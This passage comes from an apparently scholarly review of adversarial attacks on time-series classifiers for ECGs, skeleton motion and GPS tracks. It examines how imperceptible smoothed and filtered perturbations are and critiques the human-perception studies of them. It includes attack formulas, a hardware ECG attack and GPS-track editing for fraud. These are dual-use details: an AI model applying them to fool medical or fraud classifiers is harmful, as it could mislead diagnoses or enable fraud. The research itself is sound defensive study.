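The paper plots one example, an ECG with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) that is misclassified as "normal" after each attack. The L2 attack left small consecutive peaks that the paper describes as almost impossible in a real heart rhythm. The soft-DTW attack left less prominent but still suspicious spikes. The smoothness attack stayed closer to the original pattern, and crowd workers also tended to judge its results closer to the originals.

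In 2022, Pialla and colleagues introduced the smooth gradient method (SGM), which minimises

−μ · D(f(x), f(x + δ)) + α‖δ‖₂ + λ · ( |δ₁ − δ₂| + |δ₂ − δ₃| + … + |δₜ₋₁ − δₜ| )

where the last sum runs to the end of the series. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the classifier's probabilities have moved. The term with λ is called a fused lasso penalty, and it adds up the absolute size of every step in the perturbation. They set μ, α and λ to 1.

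The penalty is much larger for rapid alternation than for plateaus. The alternating ±0.1 ripple over 96 samples has 95 steps of 0.2, which add up to 19. Raising the first half by 0.1 and lowering the second half by 0.1 gives a penalty of only 0.2, because there is one step. A one-cycle sine with the same L2 size gives about 0.56, so this term alone penalizes a smooth wave more than a single abrupt step.

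To compare finished series, they used a different score, which they adapted from a penalty for fitting smooth curves:

s(x) = [ (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)² + (x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄)² + … ] / (T − 1)

Each bracket is a second difference, the amount by which one step differs from the step before it. A straight line scores zero whatever its slope, as with Chen and colleagues' score. But the single square edge scores about 0.0008, thousands of times more than the sine, so this score detects an edge that the fused lasso penalty misses.

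Pialla and colleagues tested SGM against the InceptionTime classifier on all 128 UCR datasets. It fooled the classifier about as often as BIM with ε = 0.1, and its perturbations had a smaller L2 norm on most datasets. The fairest comparison for isolating the effect of smoothness is the same attack with λ = 0, which succeeded more often on almost every dataset. When they raised λ on the Beef and Car datasets, fewer attacks succeeded. They suggest that spikes and sawteeth help to fool the network, so preventing them weakens the attack.

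SGM produced the smoothest series on average and BIM the roughest. Pialla and colleagues also plotted four attacks on one series from the Beef dataset and judged that only SGM's perturbation was unnoticeable, although it had the largest L2 norm of the four. The Carlini-Wagner perturbation was much smaller but still had visible sawteeth. This is a counterexample to using L2 as a measure of invisibility, but it is only one plot, and the researchers judged it themselves.

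Smooth changes may also be more likely to alter a series' true class. Pialla and colleagues checked this by using a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW as a stand-in for a human expert. On most of about 20 datasets, it usually gave the altered series the same label as the original. On three, it put every altered series into a single class. They conclude that the true classes had changed in those three datasets, but the attack may instead have fooled the DTW classifier as well.

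### Removing the slow part: SFAttack

Gu and colleagues assume the opposite, that people notice shifts in level more readily than fine oscillation. Their shapelet-based frequency-domain attack, SFAttack, puts most of the perturbation in one part of the series and removes the perturbation's slow components.

To choose the part, SFAttack looks for a shapelet, a short segment that separates the classes well. For each candidate segment, it measures how closely the best-matching stretch of every training series resembles it. It then splits the series into those that contain a close match and those that don't, and calculates how much the split reduces uncertainty about the class:

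information gain = E(D) − (|D₁|/|D|) · E(D₁) − (|D₂|/|D|) · E(D₂)

D is the whole set, D₁ and D₂ are its two parts, and E is entropy, which is highest when the classes are evenly mixed. A set of ten normal and ten abnormal heartbeats has an entropy of 1 bit. If a segment closely matches nine of the normal beats and one of the abnormal beats, D₁ and D₂ each have an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the gain is 0.53 bits. If it matches half of each class, the gain is zero.

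The attack then computes

p = g_S / ‖g_S‖₂ + 0.1 · g_R / ‖g_R‖₂

where g_S holds the slopes inside the shapelet and g_R the slopes in the rest of the series. The part outside the shapelet therefore has a tenth of the L2 size of the part inside. Gu and colleagues call this a local perturbation, but they set the shapelet length ratio to 0.5. If that means half the series, the "local" part of a 96-sample heartbeat is 48 samples long.

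Next comes the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the perturbation as a sum of waves. The weight of wave k is

wₖ = dₖ · Σ pₙ · cos( π(2n + 1)k / 2T ), for n from 0 to T − 1

where dₖ is a scaling constant. Wave 0 is a constant shift, and higher values of k are faster waves. SFAttack sets the weights below k = T/4 to zero and adds the remaining waves back together. This is a high-pass filter, and the slowest ripple it keeps repeats every eight samples. Finally, the attack scales the result back up to its previous L2 size.

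That last step can turn a plateau into a spike. The earlier example perturbation raises the first half of a heartbeat by 0.1 and lowers the second half by 0.1. The filter removes about 98% of its squared size and leaves a short ripple around the jump in the middle. To restore the original L2 size, the attack has to multiply the ripple by about eight, which moves the two samples beside the jump by about 0.6 in opposite directions. Real gradients are less tidy, but an L2 budget doesn't rule out such a spike.

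Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack on heartbeats, gestures (UWave) and speech sounds (Phoneme), using three classifiers for each. SFAttack fooled the classifiers 83% of the time on average, compared with about 81% for both PGD and SGM. They report that it reduced the size of the perturbation by about 17.4%. The reduction ranged from about 6% to 23% when measured against the smallest perturbation from any other method in each of the nine tests.

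The units of these sizes are unclear. For heartbeats, the listed L2 values run from about 10 to 19, although every attack had a budget of 0.25. Moving all 96 samples of a heartbeat by 0.25 would give an L2 norm of only 2.4. A z-normalised heartbeat has a norm of 9.8, so a perturbation of 10 would be larger than the heartbeat itself. The values may be totals over several series or use some other scale. The percentage can still be meaningful, but readers can't convert it into a visible height on a plot.

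Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time, using heartbeats and the InceptionTime classifier:

| Version | Success rate | L2 | Low-frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFAttack | 82.6% | 13.25 | 2.41 |
| Random segment instead of a shapelet | 81.9% | 15.28 | 3.10 |
| No DCT filter | 82.5% | 14.67 | 5.39 |

The shapelet did more to reduce the L2 size, and the filter did more to reduce the low-frequency score. Unlike the smoothness penalty in SGM, the filter didn't reduce the attack's success here. The low-frequency score measures the L2 size of the slow components, which the filter removes, so a lower score confirms that the filter works but doesn't show that the perturbation is harder for people to see.

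Gu and colleagues measure imperceptibility with L2, DTW and the low-frequency score, and they plot an example, but no person judged the altered series. They describe their main assumption, that rapid oscillation is harder to see, as intuitive, and they took the idea of filtering from attacks on images. But small changes can hide in a natural image because it already has texture, as Tamura and colleagues point out, while a smooth pen stroke or a clean heartbeat has very little.

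### The same size, opposite scores

Whether a perturbation counts as well hidden depends heavily on the measure. For example, one perturbation of a 96-sample heartbeat might alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, while another is a single cycle of a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. Both have an L2 norm of about 0.98, but the sine wave has a larger maximum change.

| Measure | Alternating ±0.1 | One-cycle sine | Favours |
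|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | neither |
| L∞ | 0.10 | 0.14 | alternating |
| ECGadv's smoothness score | 0.040 | 0.000042 | sine |
| Second-difference score | 0.16 | 0.00000019 | sine |
| Running-sum Wasserstein distance | 4.8 | 207 | alternating |
| L2 size below SFAttack's cutoff | 0.05 | 0.98 | alternating |

The smoothness score from Chen and colleagues' ECGadv attack is more than 900 times lower for the sine than for the alternating ripple. The second-difference score is more than 800,000 times lower for the sine, because it squares a difference between differences. But the Wasserstein distance is 43 times lower for the ripple. None of these ratios measures how much more visible one perturbation is than the other.

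On the 300-pixel plot used earlier, the alternating perturbation changes each jump between neighbouring samples by 10 pixels. The sine moves the line by up to 7 pixels but changes each jump by less than half a pixel. On a clean heartbeat at this zoom level, most people would presumably spot the alternating perturbation first, which agrees with the two smoothness scores.

Wang, Xiong and Lou argue in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) that the Wasserstein distance reflects human perception better than a norm does, and they give the running-sum formula. Their attack adds a step to PGD. After clipping the perturbation to an L∞ limit at each iteration, it pulls the series back until its Wasserstein distance from the original is small enough. The attack succeeded on at most 62% of heartbeats in ECG200 and 100% of those in the five-class ECG5000 dataset.

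Wang, Xiong and Lou plot two adversarial examples that both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.99, and they find the one with L∞ clipping much less noticeable. Two curves with the same Wasserstein distance can therefore look quite different, and L∞ clipping seems important for hiding the perturbation. Their evidence for invisibility consists of plots like this one.

As in Wessell's example, some of the numbers don't fit the formula. Wang, Xiong and Lou mention adversarial examples with a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 and a largest single change of 0.2, but a change that large would make the running-sum distance at least 0.2. The advantage of sawteeth in the table may therefore not hold for the version of the distance used in their experiments.

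### A perturbation hides in noise that resembles it

Apart from L2 and L∞, the scores in the table depend on the perturbation's shape, but none of them take into account the curve it is added to. Noise in that curve can make a perturbation harder to notice. Suppose a heartbeat recording has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each sample. The noise contributes about 0.0006 to the recording's second-difference score, and the alternating ripple adds 0.16, more than 250 times as much. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, it contributes 0.24. The same ripple then adds only two-thirds as much as the noise, and a viewer could mistake the result for a slightly worse recording.

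Rapid noise hides the sine less well, because the eye can average over the jitter and follow the trend beneath it. A slow perturbation hides better in slow variation. If the baseline of a recording already wanders by 0.3, another smooth bump of 0.14 is unremarkable. On a perfectly level baseline, a viewer could notice the bump by comparing it with the original, but might still accept it without that comparison, since a gentle rise can be part of a real heartbeat and an even zigzag is unlikely to be.

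ECGs can contain both slow and rapid noise. Chen and colleagues mention baseline wander, below 0.05 Hz, and power-line interference, at 50 or 60 Hz. At 300 samples per second, SFAttack's filter would keep components from 37.5 Hz upwards, a range that includes the power-line interference. The kernels used by Han and colleagues would shrink even the slowest of those components to about 18% of its amplitude. The two methods therefore keep largely different parts of a perturbation, and each part could resemble a natural kind of noise. However, recording devices usually filter out both kinds, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass a perturbation off as noise.

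The case for smoothing is strongest for clean curves such as a filtered ECG or a pen stroke. SFAttack's assumption is more plausible for speech sounds, which already oscillate rapidly, or for jittery sensor readings. The answer may vary even within one dataset. Baronov and colleagues found that their generated perturbations sometimes looked smoother than iFGSM's, but in other cases iFGSM's were better hidden.

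None of these attacks measures the noise in the recording it alters. Han and colleagues apply the same five kernels to every ECG, and the roughness penalties in SGM and in Chen and colleagues' attack depend only on δ. SFAttack uses the same cutoff, T/4, for heartbeats, gestures and speech, so it always keeps ripples that repeat every eight samples, whether that takes a millisecond or a second.

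## What did people notice when researchers tested them?

Only a few researchers have shown altered time series to people. Their results mostly favour smooth perturbations over jagged ones, but none tested SFAttack or any other attack that deliberately keeps the rapid changes. They also asked viewers different questions. Some results that papers present as proof of invisibility show that people noticed something.

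### Forced choice and d-prime

In a forced-choice test, a viewer sees an original and its altered copy and has to say which one is altered. A viewer who sees no difference has to guess and will be right about half the time, so an invisible perturbation should produce a score near 50%. A score near 0% would show that the perturbation is visible, just as a score near 100% would, because viewers could be wrong that consistently only if they saw the difference and mistook the original for the altered copy.

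When viewers see one series at a time and say whether it is altered, the share of altered series they catch is not enough to measure how well they detect alterations, because a viewer who calls everything altered catches them all. Suppose one viewer flags 70% of the altered ECGs and 30% of the untouched ones, while a more suspicious viewer flags 90% and 60%. The second viewer catches more altered ECGs but is no better at telling them from untouched ones.

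A measure called d-prime (d′) puts both types of test on one scale. It assumes that how odd a series looks to the viewer varies from series to series along a bell curve, and that altering the series shifts the curve. d′ is the size of that shift in standard deviations, and it is 0 when viewers perform at chance.

pair: d′ = √2 · z(share correct)

single series: d′ = z(share of altered series flagged) − z(share of untouched series flagged)

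Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The two readers above both have a d′ of about 1.0. An unbiased reader with a d′ of 1 answers correctly 76% of the time when shown pairs but only 69% of the time when shown one series at a time, because with a pair the reader has two impressions to compare.

### Can people pick out the altered copy?

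Han and colleagues gave this test to two clinicians, a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology (the heart's electrical system). Each saw 100 pairs with an ECG altered by PGD and 100 pairs with an ECG altered by the smoothed attack. On average they picked out 95% of the PGD examples and 62% of the smoothed ones.

These scores correspond to a d′ of about 2.33 for PGD and 0.43 for the smoothed attack. A clinician who guessed whenever they couldn't see the perturbation would get the same scores by seeing it in 90% of the PGD pairs and 24% of the smoothed pairs.

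Han and colleagues describe their smoothed examples as indistinguishable from the originals, but the two clinicians' combined score of 62% is above the 50% expected from guessing. If we treat the 200 judgements as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 69%. The real interval is probably wider, because two people's answers about similar material are not fully independent. The electrophysiologist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. Somebody guessing on 100 pairs would get 65 or more right about once in 570 attempts, and 59 or more about once in 23. So the electrophysiologist almost certainly noticed a difference, and the other clinician may have.

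The gap between 95% and 62% is too large to be luck, but smoothness may not explain all of it. Han and colleagues gave both searches the same L∞ cap, but then averaging neighbouring values makes a perturbation smaller as well as smoother. The clinicians may therefore have had smaller changes to detect.

In a much larger test, Chen and colleagues instead asked people which of two altered ECGs was closer to the original. The participants were 57 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with no medical expertise. They saw the original alongside the two altered copies, which were made by minimising different measures. Five workers judged each of the 600 comparisons per pair of measures, for 9,000 judgements in all.

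The smoothness attack won the majority vote against the L2 attack in 81.34% of comparisons, but majority votes exaggerate a preference. If 55% of people prefer one option, a panel of five will choose it about 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report how many comparisons ended with four or five votes for the same side. From those counts, the smoothness attack must have received between 64% and 78% of the individual votes, which is still a clear preference.

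Adding a small L2 penalty to the smoothness score made little difference. The combined version beat the L2 attack in 84% of comparisons but lost to plain smoothness in about 60% (between 52% and 61% of individual votes). Chen and colleagues report that the preferences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

As in Eichmann and Zgraggen's study, the workers only had to choose the closer of two curves. Their votes are good evidence about which measure to minimise, but very weak evidence about whether anyone would notice the resulting perturbation.

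Some of the most careful tests come from research on human movement, where classifiers identify a person's action from the positions of their joints over time, which form a multivariate time series. Viewers watch an animated skeleton rather than a plot, so the results may not carry over to line charts. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) introduces an attack called SMART, which penalises changes to joint acceleration and bone lengths, and tests it on 41 people.

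In the strictest test, participants watched two skeletons side by side and knew that the left one was the original. The right one was either an altered version or an exact copy, and they had to say which. The researchers excluded anyone who correctly identified fewer than 80% of the exact copies. The rest missed the change in 81.9% of the altered motions, even though they could also watch them at a third of the normal speed.

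Catching only 18.1% of the altered motions may not be stronger evidence of invisibility than 62% correct in a forced choice, because people who are unsure tend to answer that nothing has changed. The result depends on how often participants wrongly reported a change in the exact copies, and the paper says only that most were close to 100% accurate on those. If they reported a change in 1% of the copies, d′ is about 1.4, well above the 0.43 for smoothed ECGs. If they did so in 10%, d′ is about 0.4.

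The same test compared SMART with two earlier attacks, IAA and CIASA, after the researchers tuned all three to similar success rates. This makes the comparison fairer than most, because no attack could look subtle just by failing more often. When the attacks targeted one network, participants missed 81% of SMART's changes, 49% of CIASA's and 35% of IAA's, whose motions jittered. With a second network, they missed 87.5% to 90% of each attack's changes. With a third, they missed only 42% of SMART's. An attack's visibility evidently depends a good deal on which network it targets.

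Participants also judged SMART's motions more natural than those from an attack that minimised only the L2 norm, although SMART generally moved the joints further. The researchers call this "somewhat surprising", because work on images had closely linked visibility to the size of the change. The researchers left one dataset out of the viewing tests because its recordings already jittered so much that people could not identify the perturbations. This fits the argument that a perturbation is hardest to see in noise that resembles it.

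*Bones of Contention* (2025) describes a newer attack on skeleton classifiers and a test with 80 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers watched an original and an altered motion together and tried to choose the real one. Only 32.19% got it right, and the paper concludes that the attack confuses people visually.

Workers who were guessing would score about 50%, though. Even if each worker made only one choice, the 95% interval would run from 22% to 42%, so they were probably not guessing. Their d′ is −0.65, which is further from zero than the clinicians' 0.43. The workers could apparently tell the motions apart and preferred the altered one. Perhaps it looked more lifelike, or perhaps some workers misread the question, but either way the result is not evidence that the two motions were indistinguishable.

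### Does an altered series look real on its own?

A viewer without an original for comparison needs some idea of what a real recording looks like. Wessell tested six medical professionals from Emory University Hospital who had experience reading ECGs. In an online form, he showed them single heartbeats from ECG200 and ECG5000, plotted as plain black lines, and asked whether each was natural or computer-generated.

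Wessell used 206 altered heartbeats and 13 unaltered ones. To compare the methods on roughly equal terms, he took the altered ones, where he could, from attacks with success rates of 90% to 95%. The d′ values in the table are calculated from his counts.

| Heartbeats | Judgements | Called natural | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 78 | 51.3% | – |
| L2 attack | 180 | 40.0% | 0.29 |
| L∞ attack | 174 | 43.1% | 0.21 |
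| Wasserstein attack | 168 | 45.8% | 0.14 |
| Mixtures of L2 and Wasserstein | 714 | 43.7% | 0.19 |

The Wasserstein attack fooled readers most often and the L2 attack least often, but Wessell found no statistically significant difference between the methods. With groups of this size, he would probably have missed a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.8 percentage points, he would have needed about 1,100 judgements per method, more than six times as many as he had.

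The comparison with untouched heartbeats is even weaker. Readers called 43.4% of all the altered heartbeats natural, about eight percentage points lower than the share for untouched ones. But the figure for untouched heartbeats comes from 13 plots, and its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 62%, so the altered heartbeats may have been slightly detectable or not detectable at all.

The readers also seem to have been guessing about the real heartbeats. One of them told Wessell afterwards that physicians have very little experience with plots of a single beat. If readers cannot recognise a genuine heartbeat, their failure to spot an altered one is poor evidence that the alteration is hard to see. Wessell recommends longer recordings and more examples for future tests. He also suggests showing readers the original and asking how much the copy has been altered. This would remove much of the guesswork,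 but it would no longer test whether readers can spot an altered heartbeat on its own.

In *Bones of Contention*, the workers also rated the naturalness of 30 original and 30 altered motions from 1 to 5. The ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), which the paper presents as a sign that the attack keeps motions natural. But this result means only that the evidence for a difference fell short of the usual cutoff, and it would be odd to read it as evidence of no difference.

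A second attack in that paper shows that a motion can look plausible even when it is very different from the original. The attack replaces the lower half of the moving skeleton with the legs of somebody sitting, crouching or kneeling. Anybody who had the original would notice the change at once, but the workers' naturalness ratings again did not differ significantly from those for real motions (p = 0.06).

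Some attackers do not try to pass this test. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes a hardware attack that adds prominent noise during measurement. The paper accepts that an ECG specialist who looked at the trace could become suspicious, but it assumes that a computer makes the diagnosis. It also points out that the hospital staff who might see the trace are best placed to carry out the attack.

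### Do people still give it the same label?

The strongest results from human testing concern class labels. Han and colleagues showed their two clinicians 250 pairs of ECGs, each an original and its smoothed adversarial version, and asked whether both belonged to the same class. On average, the clinicians said yes for 246.5 pairs (98.6%).

The same clinicians picked out the smoothed copy 62% of the time, so the two results show that a perturbation can be detectable and still preserve the label. However, a reader who sees both ECGs together may base the diagnosis of the copy on the original.

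Chen and colleagues avoided this by having three cardiologists diagnose each ECG separately. They took 12 originals, made three altered versions of each, and shuffled all 48. The cardiologists could choose normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm disorder, or noise. One of them disagreed with the dataset's label for one original. But all three gave every altered ECG the same label they gave its original, so all 108 judgements of altered ECGs matched.

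Even if the 36 altered ECGs were independent examples, that perfect score would be consistent with label changes in up to about 8% of such ECGs (the 95% upper limit). The score may also partly reflect cardiologists recognising some ECGs from earlier in the set.

The labellers said they diagnosed rhythm from the intervals between peaks, while most of the perturbations fell in the valleys. The result might have been different for a condition that shows up in the shape of a small wave. They also labelled the L2 examples as consistently as the smooth ones, so the label test could not detect the difference that the crowd workers saw.

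The cardiologists noticed the disturbances, although Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack works without arousing suspicion. The cardiologists thought of an innocent explanation, instrument noise, and that may be good enough for an attacker.

The movement studies found similar agreement. For SMART, participants chose between the true action and the classifier's wrong answer, and picked the true action for 93.32% of altered motions. The rate was 96.38% on one dataset and 86.77% on the other. Some errors may have occurred because certain actions are hard to tell apart on a bare skeleton, even when unaltered. In *Bones of Contention*, 92.5% of participants chose the original label for the altered motions.

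Wang and colleagues tested their camouflage coefficient by asking a looser version of the label question. They showed 65 volunteers, aged 18 to 60, an altered heartbeat from ECG200 plotted twice, once over the members of its true class and once over the members of the class the classifier had wrongly chosen. The volunteers said which group it fitted better, which they could do without knowing what a heart attack looks like on an ECG.

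TSFool made all seven heartbeats in this test. Their average coefficient was 0.63, so they should have fitted their true class, and the majority agreed for five of them. Overall, the true class received 258 votes and the wrong class 164, with 33 neutral. For one heartbeat, 48 of the 65 volunteers thought it fitted the wrong class better, and another was nearly tied, at 31 votes to 28.

The test used only seven heartbeats, so adding volunteers would have done little to show whether the coefficient predicts the verdict on a new heartbeat. Guessing each verdict by coin toss would get at least five of the seven right 23% of the time.

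In a second test, the volunteers compared a TSFool heartbeat with a PGD version of the same original and said which fitted the true class better. The TSFool version got more votes in all seven comparisons, 396 to 45 in total. The PGD heartbeats had an average coefficient of 0.97, so the result agrees with the measure. But PGD also distorted the heartbeats more and often left them jagged. The volunteers might have rejected those traces for their roughness, which barely affects the coefficient. A better test would compare heartbeats that are equally rough but have different coefficients.

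### What the tests didn't control

A study can collect many judgements from only a few people. Han and colleagues had two medical readers, Chen and colleagues had three, and Wessell had six. Showing Han's two readers another thousand pairs would measure their own scores very precisely, but we still would not know how a third reader would do.

The participants' backgrounds also matter. *BASAR* (2021), which presents a black-box attack on skeleton classifiers, used the same three tests as SMART with 50 people. A longer paper on that attack, *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), reports that about a quarter of its participants had research expertise in activity recognition or adversarial attacks, and another 20% knew deep learning or computer vision. These people know what artefacts look like, so they may be harder to fool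 than the public, but they are not a substitute for cardiologists in judging heart signals.

Differences between participants' screens are another problem. Mechanical Turk workers use their own devices, and Wessell's readers filled in an online form. The size of a plot affects how far a perturbation moves the line, so the same ECG could look plainly altered to one participant and unaltered to another, and the average would not reflect what either of them saw.

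The ECG studies also don't describe any practice rounds with feedback. Without practice, a clinician who has never seen an adversarial ECG has to work out what to look for during the test. An insurance examiner who saw the same attack every week might learn to recognise its ripples, and the 62% figure could then be far too low.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Han and colleagues' clinicians and Wessell's readers knew that some of the recordings were fake and were looking for them, so they may have noticed more than a busy cardiologist reading routine ECGs would. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

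### How to measure a visibility threshold

Most of these studies tested each attack at one strength, which can show whether people noticed that perturbation but not how small it would have to be to go unnoticed. *Bones of Contention* comes closest to finding that threshold. It raised the L∞ budget in steps and set its limit at 0.4, because the average naturalness rating fell below neutral beyond that point. This is a lenient standard, since many people could notice a change well before the average rating drops to neutral.

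Image researchers have already developed several parts of a better test. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants first saw an untouched image with a strongly altered one, then another untouched image with a barely altered one, so they knew how subtle a change could be. They then judged 50 images, consisting of ten photographs in five versions each, one untouched and the others altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

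*How Real Is Real?* (2024) requires people to pass a colour-vision check and then pick out the modified image in at least five pairs before they take the main test. In *SCOOTER* (2025), each participant sees 106 images, some real and some modified, and rates how likely each one is to be modified. Six of the images are attention checks, and anyone who fails two or more counts as inattentive. Researchers can also remove people who answer too quickly or keep choosing the same option.

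A similar test for ECGs could work like this:

1. Use recordings with several heartbeats, drawn at the scale that cardiologists normally read, on identical screens at a fixed distance. At the usual paper speed of 25 millimetres per second, a recording with 300 samples per second has 12 samples in each millimetre, so a sawtooth that is obvious on an enlarged heartbeat might blur into a thicker line.
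2. Train the readers on altered ECGs, with the answers, until their scores stop improving.
3. Take one perturbation for each recording and multiply it by different factors, so that its largest change is 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. The shape stays the same and only the size varies.
4. Show each original beside one altered copy, with the sides chosen at random, and ask which is altered. Each reader should see each recording at only one size, because a large perturbation would give away where to look for a small one.
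5. Repeat the test with smooth and jagged perturbations, on clean and noisy recordings. Include random noise of the same size and smoothness, to check whether there is anything special about adversarial changes.

The researchers would then fit a curve to the results. A common choice is

share correct = 1 − ½ · exp( −(s/a)ᵇ )

where s is the size of the perturbation, a sets where the curve rises and b sets how steeply. The share starts at 50% when s is 0 and approaches 100% for large changes. Suppose the best fit is a = 0.1 and b = 2. Readers would then be right 52% of the time at a size of 0.02, 61% at 0.05, 82% at 0.1 and 99% at 0.2. If we define the threshold as a d′ of 1, or 76% correct, it would be about 0.086.

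Plotting the attack's success rate against the same sizes would show whether it can fool the classifier below the threshold. Most readers might miss an attack that needs a change of 0.05, but they would certainly notice one that needs 0.3. The curves for smooth and jagged perturbations could also settle much of the dispute between SFAttack and the smoothing methods, at least for ECGs.

Researchers could justify calling a perturbation invisible by setting a limit in advance, such as 55% correct, and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below it. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough. With 400 independent judgements and a score of exactly 50%, the 95% interval runs from 45.1% to 54.9%, which just meets that limit. Testing every combination of five sizes and two shapes would take 4,000 judgements, or 200 from each of 20 readers. That is fewer than Chen and colleagues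 collected, but cardiologists cost more to hire than crowd workers.

This design measures whether people can tell a pair apart. Testing whether an altered ECG looks plausible on its own would require a different design, because asking "is this one fake?" makes the reader suspicious. Researchers could mix a few altered ECGs into a normal batch, ask cardiologists to diagnose them all, and let them flag any recording they distrust. The cardiologists would have to agree beforehand to a study that hides its purpose until the end. If they flagged 12% of the altered ECGs and 10% of the untouched ones, d′ would be only about 0.1, even if trained readers could pick the same altered ECGs out of a pair every time.

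## What counts as invisible in a recorded GPS track?

People usually look at a GPS track on a map, where comparing it with the streets can expose an edit that would pass unnoticed in a plotted curve. But on a map of a whole city, moving a point by a hundred metres shifts it by about one pixel, and the map doesn't show how fast the vehicle was going.

The attacks in this section target classifiers that read stored tracks, and the attacker edits the record instead of driving a different route. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are You Moving as You Claim* that anyone who controls the phone can easily do this, because software on it can replace the positions an app receives. They mention ride-hailing drivers who invented trips to collect bonuses.

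### Recognising the vehicle and the driver

A transport-mode classifier uses clues such as speed, acceleration and the pattern of stops to classify a track as walking, cycling, or riding in a bus, car or train. A driver-identification classifier relies on a person's habits, such as favourite areas and working hours. *Siamese Multiple Attention Temporal Convolution Networks for Human Mobility Signature Identification* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents one for taxi drivers that is designed to handle long tracks.

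In both tasks, the trip itself determines the true class, so editing the file afterwards can't change it. A viewer might recognise a walk from its speed, but nobody could be expected to tell 500 taxi drivers apart from their tracks on a map. So asking experts whether the label has changed, which gave the strongest results for ECGs, is of little use for driver identification.

How large an edit must be to affect a classifier depends on how the classifier reads the track. *Blurred Encoding for Trajectory Representation Learning* (2025) describes three common forms: raw GPS points, cells of a grid laid over the city, and road segments. Cells and segments lose detail by grouping points together. If a classifier reads only cells, moving a point 500 metres doesn't change the input unless the point enters another cell, and near a border a one-metre move is enough to do that.

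### From degrees to metres

GPS logs usually give positions in degrees. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so 0.001 degrees is about 111 metres, enough to put a car on another street. A degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so 0.001 degrees of longitude is about 103 metres in Shenzhen and 85 in Beijing.

The table shows how far a change in latitude would move a point on three maps, each 1,000 pixels wide. The map with the widest coverage spans 90 kilometres, roughly the width of Shenzhen.

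| Change in latitude | Distance | 90 km map | 5 km map | 1 km map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001° | 1.1 m | 0.01 pixels | 0.2 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 0.0001° | 11 m | 0.1 pixels | 2 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 0.001° | 111 m | 1.2 pixels | 22 pixels | 111 pixels |
| 0.01° | 1.1 km | 12 pixels | 222 pixels | 1,110 pixels |

A change of 0.001 degrees is almost invisible on the city map, but on the most zoomed-in map it moves the point by a ninth of the map's width. Anyone viewing the track at that zoom level could see a car driving through buildings.

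Sign-based attacks such as FGSM make this worse, because they change latitude and longitude together. With a cap of 0.001 degrees on each, a full step in Shenzhen moves a point about 151 metres diagonally. If the car was on a north–south road, every edited point would fall off the road.

Rescaling the coordinates can hide how large the edits are. For ST-iFGSM, their attack on driver identification, Hu and colleagues used a map of Shenzhen that covers 0.43 degrees of latitude and 0.88 degrees of longitude. If we scaled both to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 would allow moves of about 480 metres north or south and 900 metres east or west. In *RobTC*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) cut the accuracy of three transport-mode classifiers from 81–83% to between 4% and 22%. However, they scaled coordinates this way and set ε to 16, which, taken literally, is 16 times the width of their map.

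### Borrowing attacks from images

The early attacks on transport-mode classifiers came directly from image research. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Mobile Multimedia Data*, used a neural network to convert tracks into an image format, trained classifiers on the converted tracks and attacked the classifiers with FGSM. The adversarial examples transferred well to other models.

A change to such an image has no obvious size in metres. An attacker who can edit only the GPS log would have to convert the altered image back into positions and times, and the attack might no longer work after the conversion. This problem also appeared in the CERN study.

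A year later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The Security of Internet of Vehicles Network*, applied three image attacks to GPS data: FGSM, BIM and the one-pixel attack. The one-pixel attack is a black-box method that here changes a single point of the track instead of a single pixel. They report that small perturbations fooled the classifiers with high confidence. They used dynamic time warping (DTW) to measure how similar the altered tracks were to the originals.

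DTW reasonably measures whether two tracks follow the same route, but it can fail to detect differences that distinguish one mode of transport from another. As with the gaps between heartbeats, repeating a value adds nothing to the DTW distance, so an attacker could insert a pause at every bus stop into a car's track, making its pattern of stops suggest a bus without changing the line on the map.

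The one-point attack has the opposite problem, because it edits only one point but leaves a long spike on the map. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and the phone records a position every five seconds. Moving one point 111 metres to the side implies a speed of about 22 metres per second (80 km/h) on the way out and again on the way back.

### ST-iFGSM: editing as few points as possible

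Hu and colleagues designed ST-iFGSM to limit both the number of edited points and the distance each one moves. For a track x and a perturbation δ, the attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and a changed label

where ‖δ‖₀ counts the edited points and ε is a distance in kilometres. It works as follows:

1. Mark every point in the track as editable.
2. Take one or more sign steps that raise the model's loss, moving only the editable points and keeping each within ε of its original position.
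3. Calculate the slope of the loss at each point of the altered track. Restore the point with the smallest slope to its original position and mark it as no longer editable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model gives the right answer again, then return the last version that fooled it.

This search doesn't guarantee the smallest number of edits. A small slope means moving the point slightly further would make little difference, but the move already made may have been important. The attack can therefore restore a point whose move was necessary and stop too early.

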